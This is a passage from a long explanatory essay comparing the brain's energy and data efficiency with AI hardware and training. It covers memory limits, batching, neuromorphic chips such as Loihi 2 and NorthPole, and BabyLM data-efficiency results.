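The largest system in Olin-Ammentorp's survey has 288 gigabytes of memory. By the estimate in the previous section, the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, or about 200 to 2,000 times as much. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes, so the synapses hold about 140 to 1,400 times as much as it does.

More chips can make up the difference, but they take far more power than a brain. A rack of MI455X chips holds 31 terabytes, so matching one brain's memory would take 2 to 19 racks, which would draw roughly 0.5 to 5 megawatts. The result is nearly the same using Nvidia's figures for its 100-megawatt site, which has 12,000 terabytes of fast memory on the GPUs, enough for 20 to 200 brains at 0.5 to 5 megawatts each. That is 25,000 to 250,000 times the power of a brain. Including the slower memory attached to the site's other processors would lower the power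 to between 0.14 and 1.4 megawatts per brain.

This gap matters only to the extent that useful work requires that much memory. A network with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on two MI455X chips. If such a network can do a job as well as a person, the brain's unused capacity doesn't lower the cost of having a person do it.

Memory is also improving more slowly than arithmetic. According to AMD, the MI455X has four times the peak 4-bit speed of the MI355X but only 1.5 times the memory capacity. ServeTheHome attributes this slow growth to the slowly rising density of memory chips, which affects every accelerator maker. Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.9, from 8 to 23.3 terabytes a second, according to figures XPU.pub collected from the makers. A newer chip therefore has to do more arithmetic with each byte it reads, or leave more of its circuits idle.

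Designers would prefer to keep the weights next to the arithmetic circuits. The memory that fits there, SRAM, is very fast, but it needs six transistors for each bit, and recent manufacturing methods have hardly shrunk it. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 84 megabytes in its registers and main cache, compared with 80 gigabytes in separate memory chips beside it. Some accelerators consist of many small cores that each keep part of the network in SRAM, so only intermediate results move. Olin-Ammentorp notes that even the Cerebras CS-3, whose processor is as large as a whole silicon wafer, may need external memory for large networks.

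### The energy needed to read the weights

Chips that hold enough memory also need energy to read it. In Cannell's example from *Brain Efficiency*, a brain-sized network stores 10^15 bits of weights, about 125 terabytes, 3 centimetres from the processor. Reading all the weights takes 3,000 joules per step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. That is 15,000 times the brain's 20 watts, not counting the energy for multiplication.

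About a hundredfold of this comes from reading weights more often than a brain would use them. The example reads every weight 100 times a second, but the average synapse receives an impulse less than once a second. A machine that read each weight only when needed, 0.7 times a second on average, would use about 2 kilowatts. GPUs have trouble skipping the unneeded reads because they are fastest when they read long blocks of weights in order. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the distance the weights have to travel.

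Real hardware would use more than Cannell's figure of 300 kilowatts. About 290 MI455X chips could hold the 125 terabytes, and each could read its entire memory 54 times a second. Together they would draw at least 580 kilowatts and run at about half of Cannell's speed.

### How batching shares the cost

AI services avoid most of this energy use by batching, or processing many requests together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch before reading the next. If 1,000 copies of Cannell's network ran together, each copy's share of the 3,000 joules would be 3 joules per step. At 100 steps a second, each copy would use 300 watts, still 15 times the brain's power.

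A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally has to read its weights again for each new token. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, where b is the number of requests in the batch:

**energy per token ≈ (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k/b**

Here k is the energy for reading the weights, which is the same for any batch size b, and m is the additional energy for each request. When the batch is small, k/b is much larger than m, so doubling the batch almost halves the energy per token. As the batch grows, k/b shrinks and the energy per token levels off near m.

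Measurements of 12 language models follow this pattern. Olin-Ammentorp took the measurements from ML.Energy, a public benchmark that ran the models on H100 and B200 GPUs. As batch size grew, energy per token fell and then levelled off, while the typical delay between tokens increased. Beyond a certain batch size, which differed between models, adding requests made users wait longer without saving more energy.

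Rubin's specifications give a sense of the amounts involved. Suppose the chip runs a network of 100 billion 4-bit weights and uses all of them for every token. The weights fill 50 gigabytes, and reading them takes 2.3 milliseconds. This calculation assumes peak speeds and a constant 2,300 watts:

| Requests in the batch | Time between tokens | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 milliseconds | 5.2 joules |
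| 10 | 2.3 milliseconds | 0.52 joules |
| 100 | 2.3 milliseconds | 0.052 joules |
| 570 | 2.3 milliseconds | 0.009 joules |
| 1,140 | 4.6 milliseconds | 0.009 joules |

With up to 570 requests in a batch, the arithmetic finishes before the next weights arrive, so additional requests add no time. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than loading the weights, and doubling the batch doubles the delay. In practice the delay starts to rise earlier, as it did in the ML.Energy measurements. One reason is that, besides the weights, the chip has to read a separate record of each conversation, and requests can't share these reads. The records also take up memory, which limits the size of the batch.

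The buyer of a chip therefore chooses between low energy use and fast answers. PNY's data sheet for Rubin plots tokens per second per megawatt against the speed each user gets. According to the data sheet, Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the B200 on one large model.

### Why one brain is efficient on its own

Each synapse in the brain stores the weight it uses, so the brain doesn't need batching to share weight reads across inputs. Olin-Ammentorp emphasises that this keeps the brain efficient while it responds quickly and handles a single stream of experience.

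A brain couldn't use batching anyway. People plan, move and combine information from several senses at the same time, but they can't hold hundreds of separate conversations at once. A data centre can batch requests because thousands of customers use the same model at the same moment, and its energy efficiency per token depends on having them.

A robot that runs its own model has no other requests to combine with its own. In the Rubin example, it would use 5.2 joules per token, about 570 times as much as with a full batch. Continual learning would cause a similar problem in a data centre. If each copy of a model changed its weights in response to its own experience, as a brain does, the chip would have to read each copy's weights separately.

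## Experiments with brain-like chips

Cannell predicts that hardware will have to resemble the brain to match its energy use. Hardware that copies features of the brain is called neuromorphic. Since 2024, teams at Intel and IBM have run language models on neuromorphic hardware, and their measurements are a first test of Cannell's prediction.

### Three features and the costs they remove

Placing memory beside the calculating circuits saves most of the energy used to move weights. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy used by the logic for one digital multiply-accumulate at 0.1 to 5 picojoules (1 picojoule = 1,000 femtojoules). Fetching one of its numbers from memory can take hundreds of picojoules. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026), a study of three language models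 on recent Nvidia GPUs, likewise explains the energy per token by the bytes a chip reads and the time it takes. IBM (2024) says its NorthPole chip stores memory near the calculating circuits, as the brain does, and has no off-chip memory.

Sending signals only when something changes saves both communication and calculation. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cameras that report changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Suppose an ordinary camera sends a million pixels 30 times a second at 8 bits each, or 240 million bits a second. If 1% of the pixels change between frames, an event camera sends only 300,000 reports a second. Each report needs about 20 bits to identify its pixel, so the total is 6 million bits a second, a fortieth as much. If 40% of the pixels changed, the saving would disappear. Intel's Loihi 2 chip applies the same principle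 to its artificial neurons, which send each other only non-zero messages, so it too saves most when activity is low.

An analog grid goes further and multiplies inside the memory itself. Horizontal wires carry the inputs as voltages, vertical wires collect the outputs, and an adjustable resistor joins them at each crossing. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance (the inverse of the resistance), so the conductance serves as the weight. Currents that flow into the same vertical wire add up without any further circuit:

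**output current = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …**

With inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts and conductances of 30 and 10 microsiemens, the wire carries 3 + 2 = 5 microamps.

The trouble is that the rest of the computer is digital. Each input needs a converter that turns a number into a voltage, and each output needs one that turns a current back into a number. A grid with N rows and N columns performs N² multiplications but needs only N converters of each kind:

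**energy per multiplication = energy in the resistor + (input conversion + output conversion) ÷ N**

Suppose the resistor uses 1 femtojoule per multiplication and the two conversions together use 2,560. In a grid with 256 rows, conversion adds 10 femtojoules to each multiplication. A digital multiply-accumulate at 100 femtojoules, the low end of the range above, uses 100 times as much energy as the resistor alone, but only about 9 times as much as the resistor and conversion together. With 64 rows, the ratio falls to about 2.4. A larger grid divides the conversion energy among more multiplications, but each output then adds up more products, so its converter has to distinguish more levels, which takes more energy.

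Olin-Ammentorp notes that digital multiplication is also becoming more efficient, which reduces the saving further. Olin-Ammentorp thinks analog grids can succeed only if signals stay analog from one step to the next or designers find more efficient conversions, such as representing a number by the timing of a pulse.

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, think that converting between analog and digital signals is a smaller problem for HERMES, IBM's analog research chip, than variation between its memory cells and the low number of weights it stores in a given area. By their figures, HERMES performs 9.8 trillion operations per joule at low precision and 2.5 trillion in a more precise mode, compared with 5.7 trillion for Nvidia's H100. These are peak figures, not results on a shared task. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 7.6 to 9.7 trillion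 at 8 bits without analog circuits.

### A small language model on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a 370-million-parameter language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips. They chose an unusual model whose main weights take only three values, so the chips can add or subtract instead of multiplying. About 35% of these weights are zero, and Loihi 2 skips them.

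The table compares the results with those of an H100 and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a GPU module for small devices that draws at most 15 watts. Every test used a batch size of 1, and the generation figures are for sequences of 500 tokens.

| Chip and model | Tokens generated per second | Joules per generated token | Millijoules per token read, 500-token prompt | Millijoules per token read, 16,000-token prompt |
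|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | 41.5 | 0.41 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| H100, same model | 13.4 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| H100, conventional model of the same size | 22.4 | 5.5 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Jetson, conventional model, 400 million | 14.3 | 0.72 | 11.7 | 11.5 |

Loihi 2 generated text with 1/25 of the energy the H100 used on the same model, but the H100 is very poorly suited to this task. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in about 0.2 milliseconds. In the test, the H100 took 75 milliseconds per token and drew about 135 of its 700 watts, so it must have spent nearly all its time waiting, probably for software.

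The comparison with the Jetson is fairer. Loihi 2 was nearly three times as fast and used 44% less energy per generated token. It also began answering a 500-token prompt after 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 for the Jetson. But the Jetson ran a different model at 16-bit precision, and the Loihi 2 figures leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The output layer alone would need about seven more chips.

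Adapting the model to Loihi 2 did not reduce its accuracy. In a simulation on a GPU, the adapted version averaged 39.8% on six language tests, compared with 39.6% for the original. A conventional model of the same size scored 41.1%, and Qwen, a conventional model with 500 million parameters, scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of Qwen's lead to better training.

The experiments didn't include larger batches, but the results for prompts give a good idea of what would happen. A GPU processes many tokens of a prompt in parallel and uses each reading of the weights for all of them, much as it does with a batch of requests. On a 500-token prompt, Loihi 2 used about 40% less energy than the H100. At 4,000 tokens the H100 used a third less than Loihi 2, and at 16,000 it used a quarter as much.

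Even Loihi 2 needs parallel work to be efficient. It used 110 times as much energy to generate a token as to read one. Each new token has to pass through all 24 chips before the next can start, so one chip works while the other 23 sit idle but still draw power. The team had estimated 0.059 joules per generated token from measurements on a single chip, but the full 24-chip system used seven times that.

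### Larger models on NorthPole

NorthPole is an ordinary digital chip in most respects, with no spikes or analog grid, but it divides its memory and arithmetic among 256 small cores. It can read its memory at 13 terabytes a second, four times the H100's rate, but holds only 224 megabytes, about 1/360 as much as the H100.

The Next Platform reports that NorthPole processes 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process. This suggests that the design itself saves a lot of energy, at least on networks small enough to fit on the chip.

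In 2024 IBM tested a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) report that the cards served 28 users at a time and produced 28,356 tokens a second, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. The cards drew 672 watts, which works out to 0.024 joules per token. With 4-bit weights, the model was almost as accurate as at full precision.

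NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the GPU with the shortest delay, which implies that the GPU used about 1.7 joules per token. A GPU usually has to run small batches to answer that quickly. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (dmodha, 2024) reports NorthPole's advantage over a GPU running at high energy efficiency as a delay 46.9 times shorter. The 73-fold energy saving therefore applies to very fast answers, and a service whose users can wait a little shouldn't expect it.

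In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on a larger system of 84 cards in six servers. It served 28 users at once, with 2.8 milliseconds between tokens and 10,341 tokens a second in total. The adapted model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original. The servers and cards together drew 10 kilowatts, or 0.97 joules per token.

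DeBole and colleagues don't compare the NorthPole system with a GPU, but a rough calculation is possible. At 8 bits per weight, an H100 can read the whole model in 2.4 milliseconds, using 1.7 joules. If each read produces one token for each of 28 users, the GPU uses 0.06 joules per token. This leaves out the conversation records, the server and any time lost to software. Even if these multiplied the GPU's energy use by five, NorthPole would use three times as much per token.

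NorthPole's small memory explains much of this result. The model forms a chain of 81 stages, and each user's token can occupy only one stage at a time, so 28 users keep at most about a third of the stages busy. More users would keep more of them busy, but the chips' memory also has to hold each user's conversation record. Doubling the maximum conversation length to 4,096 tokens halved the number of users to 14 and roughly halved the output.

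Larger models make the problem worse. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in 28 servers. The servers would draw about 47 kilowatts in total if each used as much power as in the smaller test. At 4 bits per weight, the same model's weights take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one H100.

### How close these chips come to the brain

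Dividing a model's number of weights by the energy it uses per token gives a rough figure for operations per joule, if each weight counts as one operation per token. The brain performs an estimated 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule.

| Measured run | Operations per joule | Brain's efficiency divided by the chips' |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, generating text for one user | 0.9 billion | 4,000 to 40,000 |
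| Loihi 2, reading a prompt | 100 billion | 35 to 350 |
| NorthPole, 3 billion parameters, cards only | 130 billion | 30 to 300 |
| NorthPole, 8 billion parameters, whole system | 8 billion | 400 to 4,000 |

Chips that resemble the brain in only one or two respects do not match its energy use. Older manufacturing explains part of the gap, since NorthPole's 12-nanometre process is several generations behind that of current GPUs. But Mamaluy and colleagues note that digital neuromorphic chips use the same kind of transistors as other chips and face the same physical limits. Any advantage has to come from moving less data or skipping calculations, so it depends on the task.

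The results also don't show that hardware must resemble the brain. At peak speed, with low-precision numbers and large batches, GPUs have already reached the brain's range of efficiency, though they fall well below it in ordinary use. Mamaluy and colleagues expect the next large gains to come from new devices, which could be neuromorphic, analog or a mixture. One proposed device multiplies using two transistors and a capacitor. The group's target is 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, compared with 29 to 290 for a synaptic operation in the brain, but no measured system in their comparison reaches it.

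Cannell's prediction is more accurate for a machine that serves one user quickly. A GPU can't share its memory reads among users then, and both Loihi 2 and NorthPole had their largest advantages in this case. Of the three features borrowed from the brain, placing memory beside calculation has the best evidence.

### Cheaper multiplication or denser memory

Katti and colleagues expect analog and in-memory designs to improve energy efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100 over the next 10 to 20 years. Their baseline is a 28-nanometre chip from 2020, so they are not predicting an advantage over the GPUs of the 2030s and 2040s. If GPU efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, it would rise 60-fold to 800-fold between 2020 and the forecast dates.

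They doubt that conventional chips can keep up that pace, because they estimate that silicon's practical minimum is around 100 femtojoules per operation. But at Rubin's peak 4-bit speed, energy use already works out to about 45 femtojoules per operation, so the minimum can't apply at every precision.

Olin-Ammentorp thinks brain-inspired research should focus on dense, cheap memory and learning on the chip rather than on more efficient multiplication, which the chip industry is already pursuing aggressively. The NorthPole results support the point about memory. Two-thirds of the stages were idle for lack of work, so even perfectly efficient multiplication would have saved little, while more memory would have let the system serve more users.

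Olin-Ammentorp suggests using flash, the storage in phones, to make memory denser, because manufacturers can keep stacking it in more layers. Flash wears out after a limited number of writes, so it would hold long-term knowledge that rarely changes, while other memory would record recent experience. Some analog circuits could also help with learning, because they can directly measure how a change in an input affects the output, which a digital chip has to calculate and store separately.

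Katti and colleagues also want denser memory, so the two views differ less than the forecast suggests. They favour a ferroelectric device that Jariwala helped develop, which keeps its contents without power and stores 3 to 5 bits per cell. They describe a 128-by-128 array that holds two kilobytes. They are more cautious about learning, and expect most neuromorphic chips in the near future to run networks trained on GPUs.

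### Why few people use them

Software is a large part of the reason. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for Loihi 2's neurons and replace standard functions with approximations. They couldn't run their model on the Jetson for comparison because the programming tool it relies on isn't supported there. Katti and colleagues add that networks of spiking neurons are hard to train and that few commercial tasks naturally suit them.

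The most successful models were also developed on GPUs. Olin-Ammentorp calls this a "hardware lottery", meaning that an idea was lucky enough to suit the available machines. Neural networks succeeded because their training ran well on parallel processors that already existed. Zador and colleagues say that industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars in AI each year, nearly all of it in one type of model, the transformer, running on GPUs. IBM also needed GPUs to adapt the 8-billion-parameter model to NorthPole, which took up to two weeks on eight H100s.

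The chips are expensive because few are made. A design cost of $100 million adds $100 to the price of each chip if a million are made, but $10,000 if only 10,000 are made. NorthPole and Loihi 2 are still research chips. Analog designs also need unusual materials and manufacturing steps, and most commercial versions of the new memories store only one bit per cell.

Katti and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to join GPUs in data-centre racks soon. They see better prospects in robots and sensors, which have little power to spare and only one stream of input. An earlier Loihi chip has already controlled an insect-sized drone.

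## Comparisons of trained networks with brains: circuits and data

Brain-like chips aim to use less energy per operation. How much an operation accomplishes depends on the circuit that performs it and the experience that formed the circuit. Circuits have no counterpart to the Landauer limit, because no theorem gives the smallest circuit that could recognise a face or follow a sentence. Researchers therefore compare the brain with artificial networks that have learned similar tasks.

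### How few steps the brain needs

People recognise images within 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves the brain time for only a dozen to a hundred sequential steps. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds because the neurons in one region must collect a few impulses before sending their own to the next region. *Brain Efficiency* concludes that the depth of the brain's circuits, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, is close to the minimum.

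A circuit can be shallow and still very wide. At 10^14 operations a second, the brain performs 10^13 operations in 100 milliseconds. If a tenth of them process the picture, the brain uses 10^12 operations on it, a hundred times as many as the image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs. The comparison is rough because the brain also works out where things are and how they move, but the timing argument is clearly weak evidence about the total number of operations. Cannell agrees that the evidence on size is more complicated.

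For size, he relies on the parts of the visual system that scientists understand best. The retina compares the brightness of each point with its surroundings, which removes much of the predictable information in an image. The first visual area of the cortex, V1, then detects simple patterns such as edges. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop similar detectors in their early layers, although nobody programs them in. They do so reliably enough that a network without these detectors often contains a mistake. Sparse coding, a mathematical theory of how to describe images with few active units, explains why such detectors work well.

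Networks trained on natural images with brain-like limits on their wiring can also develop brain-like features in their deeper layers, including two separate processing streams, as in the visual cortex, and groups of units that specialise in particular categories. Cannell also thinks the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, resembles a three-dimensional version of the grid of crossing wires that analog chips use for multiplication.

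He extends the conclusion from vision to the rest of thought by arguing that the cortex is a general learning system. The areas that normally learn to see will learn to process sound if they receive signals from the ears instead. But a general learner can be much better at some tasks than others. The cortex, for example, is slow at multiplying large numbers.

### Methods that evolution could not find

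One commenter pointed out that neurons are too slow for long serial methods, and gave the example of an image-processing method that needs far fewer operations than the brain's but has to take 1,000 steps in a row. At 10 milliseconds a step, a brain would need 10 seconds, which is too slow for an animal watching for predators. A chip that took a microsecond per step would finish in a millisecond.

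The commenter thought it plausible that no such method exists for images, but was less confident about reasoning and planning. People find fast serial laptops useful, and a mind might benefit from having something similar built in.

Cannell replied that serial methods perform worse in hardware than in theory, because the usual theory treats fetching a number from memory as free. He calculates that a parallel computer 10 centimetres across could in principle do 10^16 times as much work as a purely serial one of the same size. This is a strong argument against a purely serial mind, but a much weaker one against the commenter's suggestion of a parallel mind with a small serial processor attached.

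Other critics questioned what the resemblance between brains and artificial networks proves, since both could be orders of magnitude less efficient than some undiscovered method. Cannell finds the resemblance compelling because evolution and engineering search in very different ways, and engineers did try many other approaches. But the two searches were not independent, because AI researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain. One commenter wondered whether they would have invented neural networks otherwise. Neural networks also benefited from the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds because it suits the available hardware.

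The choice of tasks is also a problem, because a comparison that excludes every task on which computers win can't show that the brain is inefficient. When a commenter mentioned arithmetic, Cannell called such tasks traditional computer science and said that artificial general intelligence means doing what brains do efficiently. Another commenter asked whether he would also dismiss an algorithm that quickly found the equations of physics from experimental data without using a neural network, but admitted to having little evidence that a vastly better general method exists. Overall, there is good evidence that the brain's early visual circuits are efficient, but very little evidence either way about reasoning.

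### Pictures and games

One advantage of comparing learning is that researchers can count examples. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has about a million labelled photographs. Cannell reports that, with five guesses per picture, untrained people get about 75% right and trained people up to 95%. The best systems of 2021 reached about 99% using all the labels. Other systems matched trained people with a tenth of the labels, though they went through the pictures several times. A person would need about 40 hours to see those 100,000 pictures once, at a second or two each.

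The person would start with an advantage, having already seen perhaps a billion images in 32 years. The artificial network also has an advantage, because it applies the same small filter across the whole picture. It therefore has to learn to detect an edge only once, while a brain has to learn this separately for each part of the visual field.

Cannell estimates that a professional Go player learns from about 40,000 games over ten years of training. AlphaGo, the first program to reach champion level, learned from about 400,000. He gives its successor, AlphaZero, a total of 40,000 as well, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. He describes 100,000 updates on 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, not the 4 million he gives. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times the professional's total.

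AlphaZero also examines far more imagined positions for each move than a person does, and learns from them, though Cannell accepts that people learn more from each position. If AlphaZero learned as much per step as a brain and ran a million times as fast, it should match ten years of human training in about five minutes, but it took about 30 hours.

### A lifetime of words

Cannell counts a human lifetime as about 10 billion steps of 200 milliseconds, each roughly one word or one glance. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 400 billion tokens, 40 times the number of steps in a lifetime. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he guesses that GPT-4 may have trained on the equivalent of 1,000 lifetimes, or 10 trillion tokens.

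The gap in words is much larger, because most of a person's 10 billion steps contain no language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Current language models typically train on trillions of words, and one trillion is 20,000 times what the five-year-old has heard.

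The ranking reverses when data is measured in bits. Cannell estimates that GPT-3's training text contained about 10^12 bits, a thousandth of his estimate for a lifetime of sensory experience. A model is therefore trained on far more language than a person encounters, but far less data of other kinds.

### Models that learn from as little text as a child

The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest since 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Its English tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), large language models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more data than children, but the winners of the first contest outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This comparison used the contest's own tests, many of which concern grammar.

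The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. People score close to 90% individually and 96% by majority vote.

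The gap is larger for harder grammar. On PoSH-Bench, which tests constructions that children rarely hear, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did little better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

The models also process more words than the word limits suggest. Most go through their text three to ten times, and ten passes through 100 million words add up to a billion words. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the early contests argued that people can return to their memories of language, but since the third contest organisers have limited models to ten passes.

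One study found that language models did equally well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. The kind of text should matter if models learn as children do, so Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently.

The 2026 contest covers more than grammar. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an entry developed by their own automated research system. On 8 September it led the 10-million-word track with an average of 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The ten leading entries they list scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, lower than GPT-BERT's 81%, perhaps because GPT-BERT had no limit on how often it could read its text. On everyday physical reasoning, the ten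 scored between 36% and 41%, when guessing would give 37.5%. Unlike toddlers, these models have only read text and have never handled objects.

### Buying data efficiency with computation

A network trained on the same text many times starts to memorise it, and its predictions for new text get worse. Researchers have several ways to delay this. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, which makes the network less likely to store accidental details. Ensembling trains several networks separately and averages their predictions, so their errors partly cancel.

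Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, combined these methods on 200 million tokens, using up to 30 times the usual weight decay. Their baseline would have needed 5.17 times as much data to do as well. In further training on mathematical text, their methods improved data efficiency 17.5-fold. The start-up Q Labs claims a tenfold gain in its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), where a group of networks with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model would from a billion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gained much less by hiding random parts of the input during training, which was worth about 1.3 times as much data.

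The larger gains take a lot of computation. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, use a standard approximation for it:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × tokens × parameters × passes through the text × number of networks**

For example, training a network of 400 million parameters on one pass through 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Training thirteen such networks for 32 passes each takes about 10^20 FLOP, over 400 times as many.

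Baron and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens. With an earlier method, the model did best at 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more computation. At its best, it was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely ones. Their own method reduced this number to below 25 at 10^20 FLOP, a 14% improvement with ten times the computation.

Even if a tenfold gain in data efficiency carried over to larger amounts of text and to the skills at which people excel, language models would still be two or three orders of magnitude less data-efficient than children. Kim and colleagues predict that their gain will persist with more data, but their experiments are far smaller than the training of a commercial model.

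Some of the brain's data efficiency may come from its size rather than from a better learning method. By the same formula, a network with 10^14 weights, about one for each synapse, would use 6 × 10^24 FLOP to learn from 10 billion steps. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, needed about 4 × 10^23. The brain has nearly 600 times as many weights and learns from a fortieth of the data. Cannell similarly says that about the same computation could train a brain-sized model for one lifetime or a model a hundredth of the size for much longer.

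Developers had good reason to train smaller networks on more text, because text was cheap and a smaller network costs less each time someone uses it. That choice is becoming harder to sustain, because training sets will catch up with the total stock of public human-written text in 2026, according to a 2024 estimate that Baron and colleagues cite.

### Why the comparison is unfair to both sides

Word counts alone understate how much data people learn from. A child who hears the word "cup" can usually see one, pick it up and drop it. Cannell thinks this accounts for much of the gap in how much language people and models need, since a text model has to learn what words mean without first learning about the things they describe. People also choose what to read and begin with easy material, while models are trained on enormous amounts of repetitive or worthless text. He suggests using a small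 network to pick out informative passages for a larger one.

People also inherit a brain that evolution has shaped. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to learn grammar from statistics alone, so they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Language models have no built-in rules of grammar. Bazin and colleagues say the BabyLM results don't prove Chomsky right, but don't refute him either, because the models still fall short of people. If he is right, a fair count of human data would have to include some of the information that evolution built into the brain.

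The comparison is also unfair to the models because they learn far more than any person. A five-year-old with 50 million words of experience speaks one or two languages and knows little law or chemistry. A commercial model learns many languages and a large share of what people have published, which is far more information than 50 million words contain. Cannell wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had far more knowledge than any individual but seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to handle new problems. Models would probably compare much better with people if we measured the words needed to learn each fact rather than each skill.

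### The computation and energy of training

Cannell estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in 30 years, which he treats as its training run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so his preferred rate of 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second gives 10^23 to 10^24 operations. The upper end of his range would require 10^16 operations a second. The number of operations used to train GPT-3 falls within his range.

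Cannell adds that the brain reads between 10^23 and 10^25 bytes from its synapses in that time. GPUs perform hundreds of operations for each byte they read, so a model can match the brain in operations and still be far behind in memory traffic. He suggests this is one reason models with brain-like amounts of training had captured much of human intelligence but not all of it. The argument depends on whether learning needs all that traffic, which batching is designed to avoid.

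A brain running at 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5 megawatt-hours. A GPU that achieved a trillion operations per joule in training, about half the peak 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's newest chip, would use 28 to 2,800 megawatt-hours for the same number of operations, or 5 to 500 times as much energy as the brain.

Olin-Ammentorp compares energy use without counting operations. He uses the whole body's 100 watts, because people learn by moving around and gathering information. At that rate, 25 years of life take about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Training the largest models takes thousands of megawatt-hours, and each thousand would support about 46 people from birth to age 25. The comparison leaves out the parents and teachers who raise a person, as well as the people who wrote the model's training text.

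A brain can also learn something new without starting again. It changes mainly the regions involved in an experience, and it can use what it has learned immediately. Standard training adjusts all of a model's weights on all of its data, and Olin-Ammentorp reports that nobody has found an equally effective method that changes only selected weights. But training a model to a given level of skill gets cheaper over time. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026, according to figures that Willison (2026) quotes.

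### What copying does to the cost

Digital weights can be copied exactly and sent anywhere, but every new lawyer has to spend years learning what other lawyers already know because a person's synapses can't be copied this way. People can share what they have learned through language, and a student can read in an afternoon what took someone else a decade to discover. This is still slower than copying weights because each student has to do the reading.

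For a model, the training cost is therefore shared:

**cost per user = training cost ÷ number of users + cost of running the model for that user**

The table shows training energy per user for a 10-billion-parameter model that took 22 megawatt-hours to train and a larger model assumed to have taken 10,000 megawatt-hours. The last column shows the energy needed to raise a separate person to age 25 for each user.

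| Users | 10-billion-parameter model | Larger model | One trained person each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 MWh | 10,000 MWh | 22 MWh |
| 1,000 | 22 kWh | 10 MWh | 22 MWh |
| 1 million | 22 Wh | 10 kWh | 22 MWh |
| 100 million | 0.22 Wh | 100 Wh | 22 MWh |

If the smaller model has a million users, each user's share of its training energy is about what a brain uses in an hour. The larger model takes less training energy per user than a person takes to train if it has more than about 460 users.

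This assumes that each user gets as much work from the model as from a trained person. It also ignores how long the person or model stays in use after training. If a person works for 40 years and developers replace the model every year, the larger model needs about 18,000 full-time users to break even. Popular AI services have many times that number of users, though most users want only a few minutes of work a day.

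Copying also changes which ways of improving data efficiency are worth the money. The cost of training an ensemble of ten networks on the same text is spread across all users, but every answer takes ten times the computation of a single network. Kim and colleagues reduce this computation by training one network to imitate an ensemble. That network is an eighth of the ensemble's size and keeps 83% of the benefit from ensembling.

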